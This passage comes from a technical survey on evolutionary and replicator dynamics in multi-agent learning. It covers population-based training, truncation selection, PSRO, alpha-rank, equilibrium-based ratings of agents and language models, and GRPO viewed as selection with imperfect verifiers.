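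### Modelling individual runs and copying populations

Two recent approaches replace the policy equation instead of extending it. Rudd-Jones and colleagues treat the network's weights as the state of the system. Each agent's next weights depend on its current weights, the experience that both agents' behaviour produces, and a random term for exploration, the environment and sampled gradients. The model covers shared weights because it tracks the weights themselves, not just the policy they produce.

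However, the update function is usually too complicated to solve, so the method can only show from recorded runs whether the weights settle, cycle or move chaotically. Unlike the replicator equation, it gives no separate prediction to compare with simulation.

The other approach does make such predictions. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models agents such as simple microrobots, each with a policy of one or two numbers and a memory of its recent results. When two agents meet, one copies the other's policy and memory. The agent with the higher remembered reward is more likely to be copied, with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Small random changes keep the policies from becoming identical.

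Jung and colleagues use these rules to derive an equation for the distribution of policies. The equation includes an effective reward for each policy that accounts for how the agents move and remember. If memories and policies follow bell curves, the theory gives explicit formulas for the mean and variance of the policies over time. These formulas agree well with simulations of individual agents, including when learning and remembering happen at similar speeds. But the simulated models are minimal, with agents spread evenly in space and no collisions.

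Variety among the agents slows the change in the mean policy of Cross learners, but speeds it up for agents that copy. Agents that copy can only spread policies that already exist, so they need variety to improve. If reward rises linearly with the policy's value and selection is weak, the mean policy changes at a rate proportional to the variance.

Copying also avoids interference between states, because the student adopts the teacher's whole policy. If that policy is a neural network, the types in the replicator equation are complete networks. Shared weights then cause no difficulty until the student starts learning on its own.

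## Analysing population-based training as selection

Population-based training combines copying with individual learning. Developers use it mainly to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size that ordinary training leaves unchanged. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the method. A few dozen networks train in parallel, each with its own weights and hyperparameters, and the program repeats four steps for each network:

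1. Train it for a while with its current hyperparameters.
2. Measure its score, for example its average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. If the score is in the bottom fifth of the population, replace the network's weights and hyperparameters with those of a random network from the top fifth.
4. After a replacement, multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2.

The third step combines selection with inheritance, and the fourth is mutation. A copy inherits everything learned by the network it was copied from, as in Lamarck's theory of evolution. The first step has no counterpart in the replicator equation, where the shares of the types change but the types stay the same.

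In a toy example from the 2017 paper, most of the improvement over separate training comes from copying. The score is 1.2 minus the sum of two squared errors, and each of two networks can reduce only one of the errors. Trained separately, both finish at about 0.4. If the weaker network copies the better one's solution every four steps and slightly changes its direction of learning, the pair reaches the maximum.

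On a set of three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, the best agent from a population of 40 reached a final score of 106 percent of human performance, compared with 93 percent for the best agent from a random search using the same number of networks. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and often worse results, while populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

### When copying follows the replicator equation

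Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, analyse a version in which the probability of copying a network is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose there are two hyperparameter settings with scores F₁ and F₂, and a share x of the networks uses the first. If all networks copy at once, the new share is

x exp(F₁) / [x exp(F₁) + (1 − x) exp(F₂)].

This is multiplicative weights with a step size of 1, so when score differences are small, the shares approximately follow the replicator equation.

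With a continuous hyperparameter h and small mutations of standard deviation σ, the density ρ of networks at each value of h follows

∂ρ/∂t = ρ [F(h) − average F] + (σ²/2) ∂²ρ/∂h².

The first term is the replicator equation, and the second is a diffusion term that spreads the population out. Borghi and colleagues proved that a large population follows a differential equation for both weights and hyperparameters. They then derived this simpler equation less formally, by assuming that networks learn much faster than they copy one another and that selection and mutation are weak.

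When learning is fast, a network's weights soon depend only on its hyperparameters and chance, so each hyperparameter setting has a single effective score. Before the weak-selection step, this score is the logarithm of the average of exp(score), which favours settings with variable results. For example, a setting that scores 0 or 2 with equal probability has an effective score of 1.43, compared with 1 for a setting that always scores 1.

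Assuming that networks soon forget their initial weights also removes one of the method's main benefits, because copying weights then makes no lasting difference. In the 2017 experiments, copying both weights and hyperparameters worked better than copying only the hyperparameters. The equation therefore describes competition between hyperparameters better than it describes the spread of well-trained networks.

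### Why truncation overshoots

Replacing the worst fifth of the population with copies of the best fifth is called truncation selection. Borghi and colleagues outline an equation for selection by rank but leave a rigorous analysis for later work. The hawk-dove game shows why truncation selection does not lead to replicator dynamics.

A prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4 give the same payoffs as the earlier hawk-dove example. If a share p of the population plays hawk, hawks earn 2 − 3p and doves earn 1 − p, which are equal at p = 0.5. If each agent always plays the same action and does not learn between rounds of selection, the population can cycle around this point. With 40 percent hawks, hawks earn 0.8 and doves earn 0.6. The worst fifth are all doves and the best fifth are all hawks, so selection replaces a fifth of the population with hawks and their share rises to 0.6. Doves now earn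 0.4 and hawks 0.2, so the next round returns the share to 0.4, and the population alternates between these two values forever.

*Complex Co-Evolutionary Dynamics* (Tǐno, Chong and Yao, 2012) gives formulas for several selection rules in an infinite population. The table shows their results for this game, starting from 40 percent hawks.

| Selection rule | Share of hawks after each of four rounds | Long run |
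|---|---|---|
| Copy in proportion to payoff | 0.471, 0.497, 0.500, 0.500 | Settles at 0.5 |
| Replace the worst fifth with the best fifth | 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 | Alternates |
| Give the better action twice the weight of the other | 0.571, 0.4, 0.571, 0.4 | Alternates |
| Copy the better of two random agents | 0.64, 0.41, 0.65, 0.42 | Jumps irregularly |

Proportional copying slows down as the payoff difference shrinks. The other three rules depend only on which action has the higher payoff, so they respond as strongly to an advantage of 0.0001 as to one of 0.2. Replacing a smaller fraction of the population makes the jumps smaller but does not remove them.

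The same problem arises in other games. Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, tested alternatives to proportional selection in games with a stable mixture of two strategies. Only Boltzmann selection, the exponential rule that Borghi and colleagues use, could reach the mixture, and only when selection was weak. The other rules led to cycles, chaos or rest points with no justification in game theory. In the hawk-dove example, if the probability of copying an agent is proportional to exp(β × payoff) and all agents copy at once, the population settles only if β is below 4.

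Tiňo and colleagues warn against applying such infinite-population results directly to finite populations. Under truncation selection, a population that starts with exactly 30 percent hawks moves to 50 percent and stays there, but one that starts with 30.1 percent alternates between 30.1 and 50.1 percent. Small rounding or sampling errors can therefore change the long-run behaviour.

Two features of population-based training can reduce the overshooting in practice. The first is that networks usually update at different times. If the program replaces one agent at a time and measures all scores again after each replacement, the share of hawks moves to one half and stays within about one agent of it. Using old scores would bring back some of the overshooting.

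The second feature is noise in the scores. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation s for every agent, and hawks earn d more than doves on average. If d is small compared with s, replacing the worst fifth changes the share of hawks by about

0.56 p(1 − p) d/s

per round. This is the replicator equation again, with its speed set by the noise. With s = 0.5, a population with 40 percent hawks moves to about 45 percent and then settles at one half. If s is below about 0.14, the mixture becomes unstable. Playing more evaluation games per agent makes the scores more accurate, but it can therefore also start the population jumping.

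Truncation still has a practical advantage because it works the same way whether scores range from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 1,000. If an agent's score does not depend on the rest of the population, as in most hyperparameter tuning, there is also no mixture to overshoot. Jaderberg and colleagues found truncation slightly better than copying the winner of a random pair when they trained image generators. The fraction replaced seems to matter little in such tuning, since *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (2023) reports only slightly better results for 25 percent than for 10 or 50.

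It can matter more in games. *Truncation selection and diffusion on lattices* (Morsky, 2017) simulated agents on a grid and found that, under one form of truncation, low thresholds reduced cooperation in hawk-dove and increased it in the stag hunt, while high thresholds had the opposite effects.

### From capture the flag to language models

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a group of 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III, the best-known early success of population-based training in a game (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018; published in *Science* in 2019). The agents received only the screen image and their game points, and played on randomly generated maps with teammates and opponents of similar skill.

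The result of a five-minute match gives too little information to learn from directly. Each agent therefore had its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. Reinforcement learning trained the agent on these rewards, while selection and mutation adjusted the rewards according to how often the agent's team won. In tests on new maps, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. After twelve hours of practice against one fixed pair of agents, two professional game testers won only 25 percent of their games.

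These results do not isolate the effect of selection, because the agents also had a new network design with an external memory. The average win rate within the population is always one half, however good the agents become, so the researchers measured progress in separate tournaments against people, scripted players and simpler versions of the agents.

Selection acts on current scores, which can be a poor guide to final ones. In image classification, reducing the step size raises accuracy at once, but the best schedules keep the step size high for much of training. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, found that population-based training reduced the step size too early. Networks trained with its schedules reached 71.7 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 76.6 percent for a hand-tuned schedule.

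Their remedy divides the population into a sequence of groups. The last group selects for current accuracy. For each earlier group, separate evaluator networks copy a member's weights and continue training them with the best hyperparameters from the next group. The members whose weights then improve fastest have the highest fitness. When an evaluator outperforms the best member of the next group, that member copies the evaluator's weights. A large step size can therefore survive even though it temporarily lowers accuracy.

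This method reached 76.5 percent. A population of 50 used about 50 times as much computing as a single training run, so it is most useful when nobody knows a good schedule in advance.

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter selection rule to eight language models learning from automatically checked answers. The rule changes only models in the bottom quarter. If such a model is moderately behind the best one, the program mutates its hyperparameters. If it is far behind, the program also replaces its weights with those of a stronger model. The program compares models after equal amounts of computation because some settings make training much slower. The table gives average accuracy late in training on a set of logic puzzles.

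| Method | Well-tuned initial settings | Poor initial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without mutation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying with mutation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

In the second row, all eight models have the same hyperparameters throughout, so the gain of 29 points from poor settings comes entirely from copying models that happened to be doing well. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) also reports substantial gains without tuning, which it attributes to luckier agents replacing unlucky ones. An equation for the shares of hyperparameter settings would predict no change here, because there is only one setting.

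On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues combined the population's final settings into one fixed configuration and trained eight new models with it. These models did better than the original independent runs but not as well as the population. This again suggests that the copied weights matter, although changing the settings during training may also have helped the population.

With well-tuned settings, population-based training mostly helps the weaker runs. The model with the best validation score reached 78.1 percent on the test puzzles with it and 78.0 percent without it. Models in one population often share ancestors, so eight good results from it are weaker evidence than eight from independent runs. Repeating the whole population's training would be a better test.

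### Choosing opponents with the replicator equation

The replicator equation can also choose the opponents that an agent trains against. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles, which build up a collection of policies for each player:

1. Play the existing policies against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
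2. Use the table to assign a probability to each policy.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
4. Add it to the collection and start again.

The choice of probabilities determines which algorithm results. Always choosing the latest opponent gives iterated best response, choosing all past opponents equally often gives fictitious play, and using a Nash equilibrium of the table gives the older double oracle method. Lanctot and colleagues also tried projected replicator dynamics, which applies small steps of the two-population replicator equation to the table, treating each complete policy as a type. After each step, it moves to the nearest set of probabilities in which every policy has probability at least γ/n, where n is the number of policies and γ sets the amount of exploration.

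For example, if γ is 0.3 and there are three policies, each policy's minimum probability is 0.1. If a step gives probabilities of 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03, the projection changes them to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Without a minimum, a policy could become so rare that new policies would never learn to play against it. Lanctot and colleagues wanted to avoid overfitting to a single equilibrium, which may leave an agent unprepared for other opponents.

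Suppose the collection in rock-paper-scissors contains only rock and paper. With γ = 0.2, the dynamics settle at 10 percent rock and 90 percent paper. Scissors earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 against this mixture, so training adds scissors. The table now contains the whole game. The dynamics circle in the whole game, so the program should use the average probabilities instead of the last ones.

The method needs all three actions in this game because the only equilibrium uses all of them. In larger games with many such cycles, the collection may need to be very large. The table also grows quickly, since K policies for each of n players require K^n entries. Lanctot and colleagues therefore developed a parallel version that estimates the probabilities without storing the table. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) mostly did poorly in the tests by Rudolph and colleagues.

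### Selecting on win rate in a cycle

When agents beat one another in a cycle, selection on win rate favours agents that beat the currently common ones. For example, an agent that always beats the most common 70 percent of opponents and always loses to the rest has a higher win rate than one that wins 60 percent of its games against every opponent.

Truncation can then eliminate strategies that the population still needs. Suppose 50 percent of agents play rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors, and a draw counts as half a win. Their win rates are 45, 65 and 40 percent. Replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth removes all the scissors players at once and leaves equal shares of rock and paper. Three rounds later, everyone plays paper, whereas all three actions would have survived under the replicator equation.

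The average win rate is still one half, so it does not show that a single scissors player could now beat the whole population. Changing the hyperparameters does not directly bring scissors back either. Individual learning can, because an agent whose opponents all play paper gains by switching to scissors. But if all the networks are recent copies of one ancestor, they may switch at about the same time, and the population then moves round the cycle together.

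Developers can reduce this risk by saving earlier agents and including them among the opponents that determine fitness. They should also record the win rate for each pair of agents. A single skill rating such as Elo, which the capture-the-flag project used to match players, cannot represent a cycle, so ranking a finished population requires a different method.

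## Ranking agents with alpha-rank

Alpha-rank scores each agent in a pool by how much of the time an evolving population would use it. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, introduced the method, which also works when agents beat one another in a cycle. Each agent is a complete trained system, such as one version of a Go program, and counts as a single strategy. The procedure has five steps:

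1. Let the agents play one another and record their average payoffs.
2. Imagine a population of m individuals that all use one agent, the resident, and switch one individual to another agent, the mutant.
3. Calculate the probability that the mutant takes over the whole population.
4. Repeat this for every pair of agents. The results define a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states with fixed probabilities. In each state, the whole population uses one agent.
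5. Rank the agents by the share of time that the chain spends at each of them in the long run.

The model assumes that mutations are very rare, so each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. The population therefore never contains more than two agents at once. This makes large pools manageable, whereas plots of the replicator equation become unreadable beyond three or four agents.

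### The probability of taking over

Individuals in the population copy one another by the Fermi rule. If the mutant earns Δ more than the resident, the number of mutants is exp(αΔ) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. Here α is the selection intensity, not the step size. A single mutant then takes over with probability

(1 − exp(−αΔ)) / (1 − exp(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if the payoffs are equal. Biologists call this the fixation probability.

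Suppose agent A beats B in 70 percent of games, B beats C in 70 percent, and A beats C in 90 percent. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, A earns an average of 0.4 more per game than B when playing B, and 0.8 more than C when playing C. The table gives the takeover probabilities for a population of 50 and a selection intensity of 0.1.

| Resident | Mutant A | Mutant B | Mutant C |
|---|---|---|---|
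| A | – | 0.64% | 0.16% |
| B | 4.53% | – | 0.64% |
| C | 7.83% | 4.53% | – |

If all payoffs were equal, every entry would be 2 percent. The two possible mutants are equally likely to appear, so the chain moves from state A to B with probability 0.32 percent per step, and from B to A with probability 2.27 percent. In the long run, moves into each state balance moves out of it, which gives shares of 86.1 percent for A, 12.1 percent for B and 1.7 percent for C. Moves from A to B make up 0.861 × 0.32 ≈ 0.28 percent of all steps, and so do moves from B to A. With a selection intensity of 1, A's share exceeds 99.9999 percent.

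Now suppose C beats A in 70 percent of games, and the other results stay the same. Each agent then beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin. The three agents are in identical positions, so the population spends one third of its time on each at any selection intensity.

Omidshafiei and colleagues found a clear ranking among seven versions of AlphaGo, with the complete version receiving all of the long-run time. Among 56 snapshots of AlphaZero learning chess, the last ranked first, with 0.39 of the long-run time, but one from 86 percent of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of several later snapshots.

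### Choosing the selection intensity

Selection intensity matters most when some results are close. In the uneven cycle below, A beats B in only 51 percent of games, while B beats C and C beats A in 90 percent. The population size is still 50.

| Selection intensity | Ladder: A, B, C | Uneven cycle: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40%, 33%, 27% | 29%, 38%, 33% |
| 0.1 | 86%, 12%, 2% | 15%, 69%, 16% |
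| 1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 5%, 90%, 5% |
| 10 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 13%, 73%, 13% |
| 100 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 32%, 37%, 32% |
| 1,000 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

At intermediate selection intensities, B does well because the only agent that beats it wins narrowly and so rarely takes over. Under very strong selection, a 51 percent win rate is as good as a 90 percent one, and the three agents tie.

Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small intensity α and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing. In this example, a developer who stopped at α = 1 would report a clear winner. Because the effect of α depends on the scale of the payoffs, as with temperature in Q-learning, the sweep should continue until α times the smallest payoff difference is well above 1. Very large values of α can cause numerical errors. At α = 1,000, the formula for a mutant that earns 0.8 less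 than the resident contains exp(800), which is too large for standard double-precision arithmetic.

### Strong selection and the response graph

As selection strengthens, a mutant that earns more becomes almost certain to take over, and one that earns less almost certain to die out. Only the order of the payoffs then matters, and the response graph represents this order. In games with several player positions, alpha-rank uses a separate population for each position, and each point in the graph is a combination of strategies, one per position. An arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player changes its strategy and earns at least as much as before.

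The chain follows the arrows until it enters an inescapable component, a set of points that it cannot leave but within which it can reach any point from any other. A strict Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is an inescapable component with one point, and a cycle can be an inescapable component with several points.

The stag hunt has two inescapable components, mutual stag hunting and mutual hare hunting. Under infinitely strong selection, the chain would stay in whichever it reached first, so there would be no unique ranking. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) describes two solutions. One is to use a large but finite α, and the other is to set α to infinity and then perturb the chain slightly.

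The two solutions can disagree. With 50 individuals per population and α = 0.1, the chain spends 99.3 percent of its time at mutual hare hunting and 0.7 percent at mutual stag hunting. Log-linear learning gives the same shares at a precision of (m − 1)α = 4.9, and a higher α raises the share of hare hunting further. If α is infinite and every losing mutant has the same tiny chance of taking over, the chain spends half its time at each outcome. A published ranking should therefore state which method it used.

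Using a single population in the stag hunt causes a different error. The one-population version compares the payoffs that a mutant and a resident get when they play each other. Hare therefore always takes over, as it does when agents imitate the opponent they have just played, and the population spends almost no time playing stag, even though stag is an evolutionarily stable strategy. The comparison works for win rates, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. In other games, using a separate population for each player is safer.

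### How the graph relates to the replicator equation

Alpha-rank is meant to approximate the long-run behaviour of the replicator equation, so its justification depends on how well inescapable components match the equation's attractors. In *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, Biggar and Shames (2022) studied the equation's final sets. Small jumps can move the policies around within a final set but not out of it. They proved that final sets always exist and that each contains at least one inescapable component, along with the component's "content", which is all the policies that produce only combinations from the component.

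Biggar and Shames conjectured that final sets and inescapable components match one to one. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) supports the conjecture for two-player zero-sum games by showing that the final set is exactly the content of the single inescapable component.

However, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the conjecture for games in general. One of their counterexamples contains a small game in which three players each choose 0 or 1, and all earn 1 if the sum is odd and nothing if it is even. From 0, 0, 0, any single switch leads to a sum of 1, and every further switch would lower the payoffs. The response graph therefore has no path from 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1, 1. But if all three players choose 1 with the same probability w, the replicator equation becomes

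dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The right-hand side is never negative. From just above 0, w rises towards one half, and from just above one half it rises to 1. An attractor that contains 0, 0, 0 must therefore contain 1, 1, 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou built a larger game in which these two combinations belong to different inescapable components. The graph of that game therefore has two possible outcomes, while the equation has one attractor. They also found a two-player counterexample.

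The match does hold under a condition that a program can check quickly in two-player games. The condition applies to every two-by-two part of the game that has exactly three of its four combinations in the component. In each such part, the two players' payoff changes from switching away from the combination diagonally opposite the missing one must add up to a loss. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) proves that, with any number of players, an inescapable component that is a simple cycle is an attractor whatever the sizes of the payoffs.

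These theorems cover which strategies survive but not how much time each one gets. In the uneven cycle, alpha-rank under strong selection gives each agent a score of one third. Under the replicator equation, the population circles an equilibrium in which A and B each have 49.4 percent and C has 1.2 percent, and its long-run average approaches those shares. Omidshafiei and colleagues report a similar contrast in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium probabilities are 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. Strong-selection scores are therefore safer for identifying the surviving agents than for predicting how often each agent would be used.

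### How many games a ranking needs

Estimating payoffs from a limited number of games can reverse an arrow in the response graph. Suppose A beats B and B beats C in 70 percent of games, but A beats C in only 51 percent. After 1,000 games between A and C, there is about a 25 percent chance that C has won more of them. If so, the estimated payoffs form a cycle, and under strong selection A's share falls from 100 percent to 33 percent.

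Rowland and colleagues calculated how many games are enough to get every arrow right. Let all payoffs lie between −M and M, and let d be the smallest difference between a player's payoffs from two strategies against the same opponents. With S combinations of strategies and K players, the response graph is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if each combination is played more than

8M² ln(2SK/δ) / d²

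times. Take two players with three agents each, a win worth 1, a loss worth −1, and an error probability of 5 percent. If the closest win rates differ by 10 percentage points, d is 0.2 and about 1,320 games per combination are enough. If they differ by 1 point, the number is about 131,600.

The corresponding guarantee for finite α is far weaker, because the number of games it requires grows exponentially with the selection intensity and the population size. For m = 50, α = 1 and payoffs between −1 and 1, it requires more than 10⁹⁰ games per combination. Real rankings probably need far fewer games than this worst-case bound, which is too large to help choose a sample size in practice.

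In practice, nobody knows the smallest payoff difference in advance. Rowland and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that keeps a confidence interval for each payoff and plays more games only where the intervals for two competing strategies still overlap. If two payoffs are exactly equal, no such method is guaranteed to stop, so a developer should set a maximum number of games.

Rowland and colleagues also show how to calculate each agent's highest and lowest possible scores, given the remaining uncertainty about the payoffs. These ranges are more informative than a single score, since a small uncertainty in one payoff can cause a large uncertainty in the ranking.

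### Many players and duplicated agents

Six players with four strategies each have 4,096 possible combinations, and with ten strategies each, a million. Each combination must be played separately. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies alpha-rank to combinations of policies in games that unfold over time. Each of these games can also take much longer to simulate.

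Omidshafiei and colleagues describe alpha-rank as tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of combinations. In *α^α-Rank*, Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019) object that this number grows exponentially with the number of players. The objection seems right for games with many players, but it matters little when two-player results are enough for the ranking. Yang and colleagues wrote a solver that avoids storing the whole chain and used it on problems with up to about 33 million combinations.

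Even in a small pool, adding copies of one agent changes the scores of the others, although their play stays the same. In rock-paper-scissors under strong selection, the population spends one third of its time on each agent. If the pool contains two identical rock agents, paper gets 40 percent of the time and each of the other three agents gets 20 percent. Scissors now loses to two of its three possible mutants, so the population leaves it twice as quickly as it leaves paper. With nine copies of rock, paper gets 47 percent and scissors only 5 percent.

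Near-duplicates are common because developers often save many snapshots of one training run. Before ranking a pool, they should look for groups of agents with almost identical results against all opponents. Rerunning the ranking with only one agent from each group shows whether duplication affects the order.

### Elo, Nash averaging and deviation ratings

Elo gives each agent a single rating and predicts win rates from the differences between ratings. In a symmetric cycle, all the ratings are equal, so Elo predicts a 50 percent win rate for every pair even if each agent always beats the next. Elo ratings also depend on how often each opponent appears.

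*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced Nash averaging, which scores agents by their expected payoff against a Nash equilibrium of the table of results. If there are several equilibria, it uses the most evenly mixed one. Copies of an agent share its probability in the equilibrium, so adding copies doesn't change any scores. The method works only for two-player zero-sum games, because other games can have many equilibria with different payoffs.

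Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, removed this restriction. Their method uses coarse correlated equilibria, the joint distributions that the average play of no-regret learners approaches. The rating of a strategy is

the expected payoff from always playing it − the expected payoff from following the joint distribution,

while the other players continue to follow the distribution. By the definition of these equilibria, no rating can exceed zero. To choose the distribution, the algorithm makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that cannot go any lower, and repeats this for the rest. Marris and colleagues proved that the resulting ratings are unique and that copies don't affect them. In two-player zero-sum games, they equal Nash averages apart from a constant.

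The table compares the methods on the ladder and on the cycle with a duplicated rock. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Method | Ladder: A, B, C | Rock, rock, paper, scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | A first, B second, C third | Paper first, scissors last |
| Alpha-rank, strong selection | 100%, 0%, 0% | Paper 40%, the others 20% each |
| Nash averaging | 0, −0.4, −0.8 | All equal |
| Deviation ratings | 0, −0.4, −0.8 | All equal |

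Under strong selection, alpha-rank cannot rank B against C because both disappear. The two equilibrium methods also measure how far each agent is behind A.

### Rating language models

Public leaderboards often compute Elo ratings of language models from comparisons of their answers to users' prompts. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how repeated prompts affect such ratings in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used 500 prompts and 17 models, one of which, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply after 250 copies, but it stayed first under their equilibrium ratings even after 500.

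Liu and colleagues treat evaluation as a three-player game. Two players choose models, and the third chooses prompts and earns more when the two answers differ in quality. To select one equilibrium, they follow the quantal response equilibrium as the temperature falls towards zero from a very high value, where every choice is equally likely. Copies would distort this starting point, because nine copies of one prompt and one of another would give the first prompt 90 percent of the probability. Liu and colleagues therefore start from a mixture that counts similar options together. With near-copies instead of exact ones, the ratings changed only gradually.

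The experiment shows that the ratings are robust to repetition, but not that the top-rated model was the best, because a model used as a judge may rate its own answers more highly, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires many judgements because it compares every pair of models on every prompt, and their number grows with the square of the number of models.

Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to August 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Four models tied for first place: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each did particularly well on a different task, such as writing code or summarising. Elo and simple averages instead produced a strict order that depended on how many tasks tested each skill.

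*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that if copies of a task don't count, an evaluator cannot use them to give important tasks more weight. It also warns that Nash averaging may assess agents on only a few of many tasks. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a small subset of prompts strongly influenced their ratings. If the mix of prompts reflects what users will actually ask, a plain average is a better measure of how agents will perform in practice. Equilibrium ratings are more useful when the mix is arbitrary or someone may have manipulated it.

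The choice of rating also affects what developers build. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, developers who added whichever model would get the highest Elo rating increasingly specialised in the skills that the prompts already overrepresented, while those who followed equilibrium ratings kept improving a range of skills. In a related test, Marris and colleagues repeatedly replaced the worst-rated quarter of a population of eight policies with new random ones. Both average payoffs and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a game that was not zero-sum.

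### Opponents outside the pool

All these methods use only results among the tested agents, so a high rank doesn't show how an agent would do against agents outside that group. Suppose a fourth agent, D, joins the ladder of A, B and C. D loses to B and C but beats A in 60 percent of games. Under strong selection, the shares change as follows.

| Agent | Share before D joins | Share after D joins |
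|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 40% |
| B | 0% | 30% |
| C | 0% | 10% |
| D | – | 20% |

Before D joined, nothing in A's score indicated that such an opponent might exist. Nash averaging and deviation ratings have the same limitation. If every agent in the pool shares a weakness, perhaps because they all learned by self-play from one ancestor, no ranking of that pool can reveal it.

An agent's rank also depends on the conditions of the games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses alpha-rank and a voting-based method to rank search algorithms designed by language models. One algorithm came first in all four test categories when each move was limited to 50 milliseconds. When each move was limited to 1,000 simulations, it came second in one category and third in another. Each algorithm competed in its own tournament, so first place in one tournament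 does not imply greater strength than second place in another.

A direct test is to freeze the top-ranked agent and train a new opponent against it, as policy-space response oracles do when they add a policy. If the new opponent wins, the developer should add it to the pool and recalculate the ranking. If it loses, the top agent may still have a weakness that the training run missed, so the test is worth repeating with several learning algorithms and starting points.

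## Applying the correspondence to language models

Papers on language models use the word "evolutionary" for three different processes, and an equation derived for one does not apply to the others.

| Process | What changes | What counts as a type |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The model's weights | A response to a prompt |
| Adaptation within a conversation | The text the model has read so far | An action in the game |
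| Selection among fixed models | The number of agents that use each model or prompt | A whole model together with its prompt |

Sometimes the claim that a system follows replicator dynamics rests only on an assumption. *TacoMAS* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs a team of language-model agents in which a judge scores each agent's contribution and another model writes feedback into that agent's memory. The paper models the agents' abilities as shares that grow with the score, as in multiplicative weights. But a memory is text and has no share, and the paper assumes that the feedback raises the team's average score as selection would. The system's good benchmark results therefore don't show that replicator dynamics describe it.

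### GRPO as selection among responses

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it down into four steps:

1. Sample a group of responses to one prompt, for example eight.
2. Give each response a reward, here 1 if the checking program (the verifier) accepts it and 0 if not.
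3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Adjust the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight responses pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the two that passed and −0.58 for the rest. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

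To derive the mean dynamics, Rad and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action. Let p be the probability of a wrong response, and let a single logit z determine it. As in softmax policy gradient, a wrong response with advantage A changes z by αA(1 − p), and a correct one changes it by −αAp, where α is the step size. If the average advantage is F₁ for correct responses and F₀ for wrong ones, the expected change in z is

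αp(1 − p)(F₀ − F₁).

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and so

dp/dt = −αp²(1 − p)²(F₁ − F₀).

Real verifiers make mistakes. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of wrong responses that it accepts. These are also the average rewards of the two kinds of response, and the third step divides their difference by the standard deviation σ. The equation for the share of wrong answers is therefore

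dp/dt = −αp²(1 − p)²(TPR − FPR)/σ.

The standard deviation depends on p. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts.

### How slowly wrong answers disappear

With the same advantages, the replicator equation would be

dp/dt = −αp(1 − p)(TPR − FPR)/σ.

GRPO has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which slows it near a pure policy, as in softmax policy gradient.

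If the verifier rejects some correct responses, σ stays above zero and the difference in advantage stays bounded, so the share of wrong answers decays exponentially under the replicator equation. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as the wrong answers disappear, the advantages grow, and the replicator equation would remove all wrong answers in finite time. Under GRPO, the decay is polynomial, and the share of wrong answers eventually falls like 1/t with the imperfect verifier and like 1/t² with the perfect one.

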